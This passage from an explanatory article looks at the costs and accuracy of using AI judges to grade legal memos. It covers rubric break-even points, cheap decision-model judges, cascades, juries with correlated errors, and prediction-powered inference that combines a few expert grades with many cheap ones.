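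These figures assume that the cheaper judge is as accurate as the lawyer. Suppose instead that, even after her regrading, the layperson's process makes four more mistakes per hundred memos than she would, and that each mistake costs as much as an hour of her time. The extra mistakes then add the equivalent of 2.4 minutes per memo, so the saving falls from 5 minutes to 2.6 and the break-even point rises from 56 memos to about 108. If each extra mistake costs more than 125 minutes of her time, the rubric never breaks even. Missing the repairs condition can cost the client five years' rent, so a mistake could easily cost that much.

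The rubric also needs more memos to break even if direct grading is quick. The lawyers in JudgmentBench took a median of 4.73 minutes to score an output with a rubric. If the senior lawyer could grade that fast without one, her three-hour rubric would need 38 memos to break even, even if the judge were free.

Most leases produce one memo, or perhaps a few drafts, so writing a rubric for each lease would rarely be worth the cost. Rubrics for benchmarks and training get more use, because every new model answers the same benchmark tasks and training can generate thousands of responses to a single task. A more general lease rubric could spread its cost over many leases, but it would probably add less accuracy on each.

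### Much cheaper judges that make the same mistakes

A decision model reads a piece of work and a list of questions about it, then returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares two of these, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models. The models judged 5,003 pairs of a piece of work and a criterion, from nine sets that people had already graded. The table includes accuracy on three of the sets: chemistry answers, HealthBench replies and essays by English learners.

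| Judge | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Chemistry | HealthBench | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.013 | 81.0% | 77.1% | 13.4% |
| Decider | about $0.012 | 80.3% | 75.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | 77.8% | 70.4% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.84 | 79.2% | 76.4% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.11 | 76.1% | 79.6% | 29.8% |

Jev took 29 seconds for all nine sets, while the language models took between 14 and 105 minutes. Jev was significantly less accurate than a language model in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and the Decider was in 5.

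However, matching these language models is sometimes a low standard. The essay criteria have five levels, so random guesses would be right about 20% of the time, more often than three of the five judges were. On a set of ratings of chatbot replies, a program that ignored the replies scored 60.0%, better than Jev and all three language models.

In the study, judging one criterion per call instead of the whole rubric at once took almost five times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini. Much of the cost comes from the reasoning and explanation for each criterion, which the models also produce when they judge the whole rubric in one call.

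#### Cascades

A cascade lets a cheap judge decide the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a more expensive one. Suppose the cheap judge keeps 150 of the firm's 200 memos. On those 150, it avoids three mistakes the expensive judge would make but makes five that the expensive judge would not. The cascade makes two more mistakes than the expensive judge alone, so accuracy falls by one percentage point, but the firm pays for 50 expensive verdicts instead of 200.

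A cascade can be more accurate than its expensive judge only if its cheap judge is right where the expensive one is wrong, and Jev rarely was. On Jev's 12 most confident mistakes from each of seven sets, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, when independent errors would have produced about 50%. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 48%.

Some of these may not be mistakes by the judges. On the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were cases where the raters disagreed with each other.

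Switching to OpenAI's and Google's more expensive models raised the cost about eightfold and threefold, respectively, but the language models still repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident mistakes. With the inexpensive models, no cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the test answers. Cascades can still save money. On seven of the nine sets, one that started with Jev matched the best language model for less than half the cost.

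#### Juries

A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. Shared errors limit its value, as Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured with nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the correct answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the jury is worth

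*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges were worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The jury got 72.0% right on the main dataset, while the best single model got 71.8%. On the other two, the best model beat the jury by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

A firm can't know in advance which model will be best, so a jury may still be safer than picking one at random. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. The results don't apply to every jury. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but combining them was more accurate than using any one alone. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model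 from another family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable than they look. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never be wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that if ten judges each assess 100 pairs, treating the 1,000 verdicts as independent makes the experiment's conclusion look far more certain than it is.

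### Correcting cheap grades with a few expert ones

Sometimes the firm only needs to know how good its memos are on average, for example to choose between two models that write them. Prediction-powered inference combines a few expert grades with many cheap ones to estimate such an average. In the weighted version that Chen, Guo and Li (2026) explain in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*,

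estimate = expert's average + λ × (judge's average on the other memos − judge's average on the expert-graded memos),

where λ sets how much weight the judge gets.

Suppose the senior lawyer gives 100 randomly chosen memos an average score of 5.0. A model judge gives the same memos an average of 6.2, and gives 10,000 others an average of 6.5. The judge's scores are 1.2 points too high on the sample and about as much too high on the other memos, so subtracting 6.2 from 6.5 cancels the bias. The difference of 0.3 suggests that the other memos are slightly better than the sample. With λ = 0.8, the estimate is 5.0 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 5.24.

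The correlation *r* between the judge's grades and the lawyer's determines how much this helps. With the best λ and far more cheap grades than expert ones, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − *r*²) × variance of the expert's grades / *n*,

where *n* is the number of expert grades. Without the judge, the variance would be the same expression without the factor 1 − *r*². The judge therefore multiplies the effective number of expert grades by 1/(1 − *r*²).

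DeCE's scores correlated with legal experts' at 0.78, according to *Thomson*, while the single-score judge reached 0.35. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between 0.40 and 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. If these correlations held for the firm's memos, 100 expert grades would be worth:

| Judge | Correlation | Multiplier | Effective number of grades |
|---|---|---|---|
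| Single score, legal answers | 0.35 | 1.1 | 114 |
| Lowest health study | 0.40 | 1.2 | 119 |
| Median health study | 0.69 | 1.9 | 191 |
| DeCE, legal answers | 0.78 | 2.6 | 255 |
| Highest health study | 0.94 | 8.6 | 859 |

The firm would need 224 expert grades with the single-score judge to get the precision that DeCE gets with 100. At ten minutes per grade, DeCE saves about 21 hours of the lawyer's time. But DeCE needs a gold answer to every question, so the saving could disappear unless the firm has many memos on each lease.

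The multiplier also depends on having many ungraded memos. At a correlation of 0.78, it falls from 2.6 to 1.4 if the firm has only as many ungraded memos as graded ones.

The weight λ matters most when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simpler version in which λ is always 1. The estimate is still correct on average, but if the judge's grades vary as much as the expert's and correlate with them at only 0.35, its variance is 1.3 times what the firm would get from the expert grades alone.

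A judge may also be of limited help when it evaluates models as capable as itself. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half, so the multiplier is at most 2. Giving the judge a reference answer or a good rubric might get around this limit by adding knowledge that the evaluated model lacks.

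The firm can also choose which memos the lawyer grades. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) develops rules for sending an item to an expensive rater when the cheap one is likely to be wrong, and corrects for the resulting uneven sampling. The expensive rater can be another model, or the same model with more reasoning. This works best when the cheap rater's errors are concentrated in certain items and the firm can predict which ones.

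None of these methods corrects the grades of individual memos. An accurate average of 5.24 can help the firm choose between two models that write memos, but the firm can't use it to find the memos that omit the repairs condition, so somebody still has to check the lease before a client relies on the advice.
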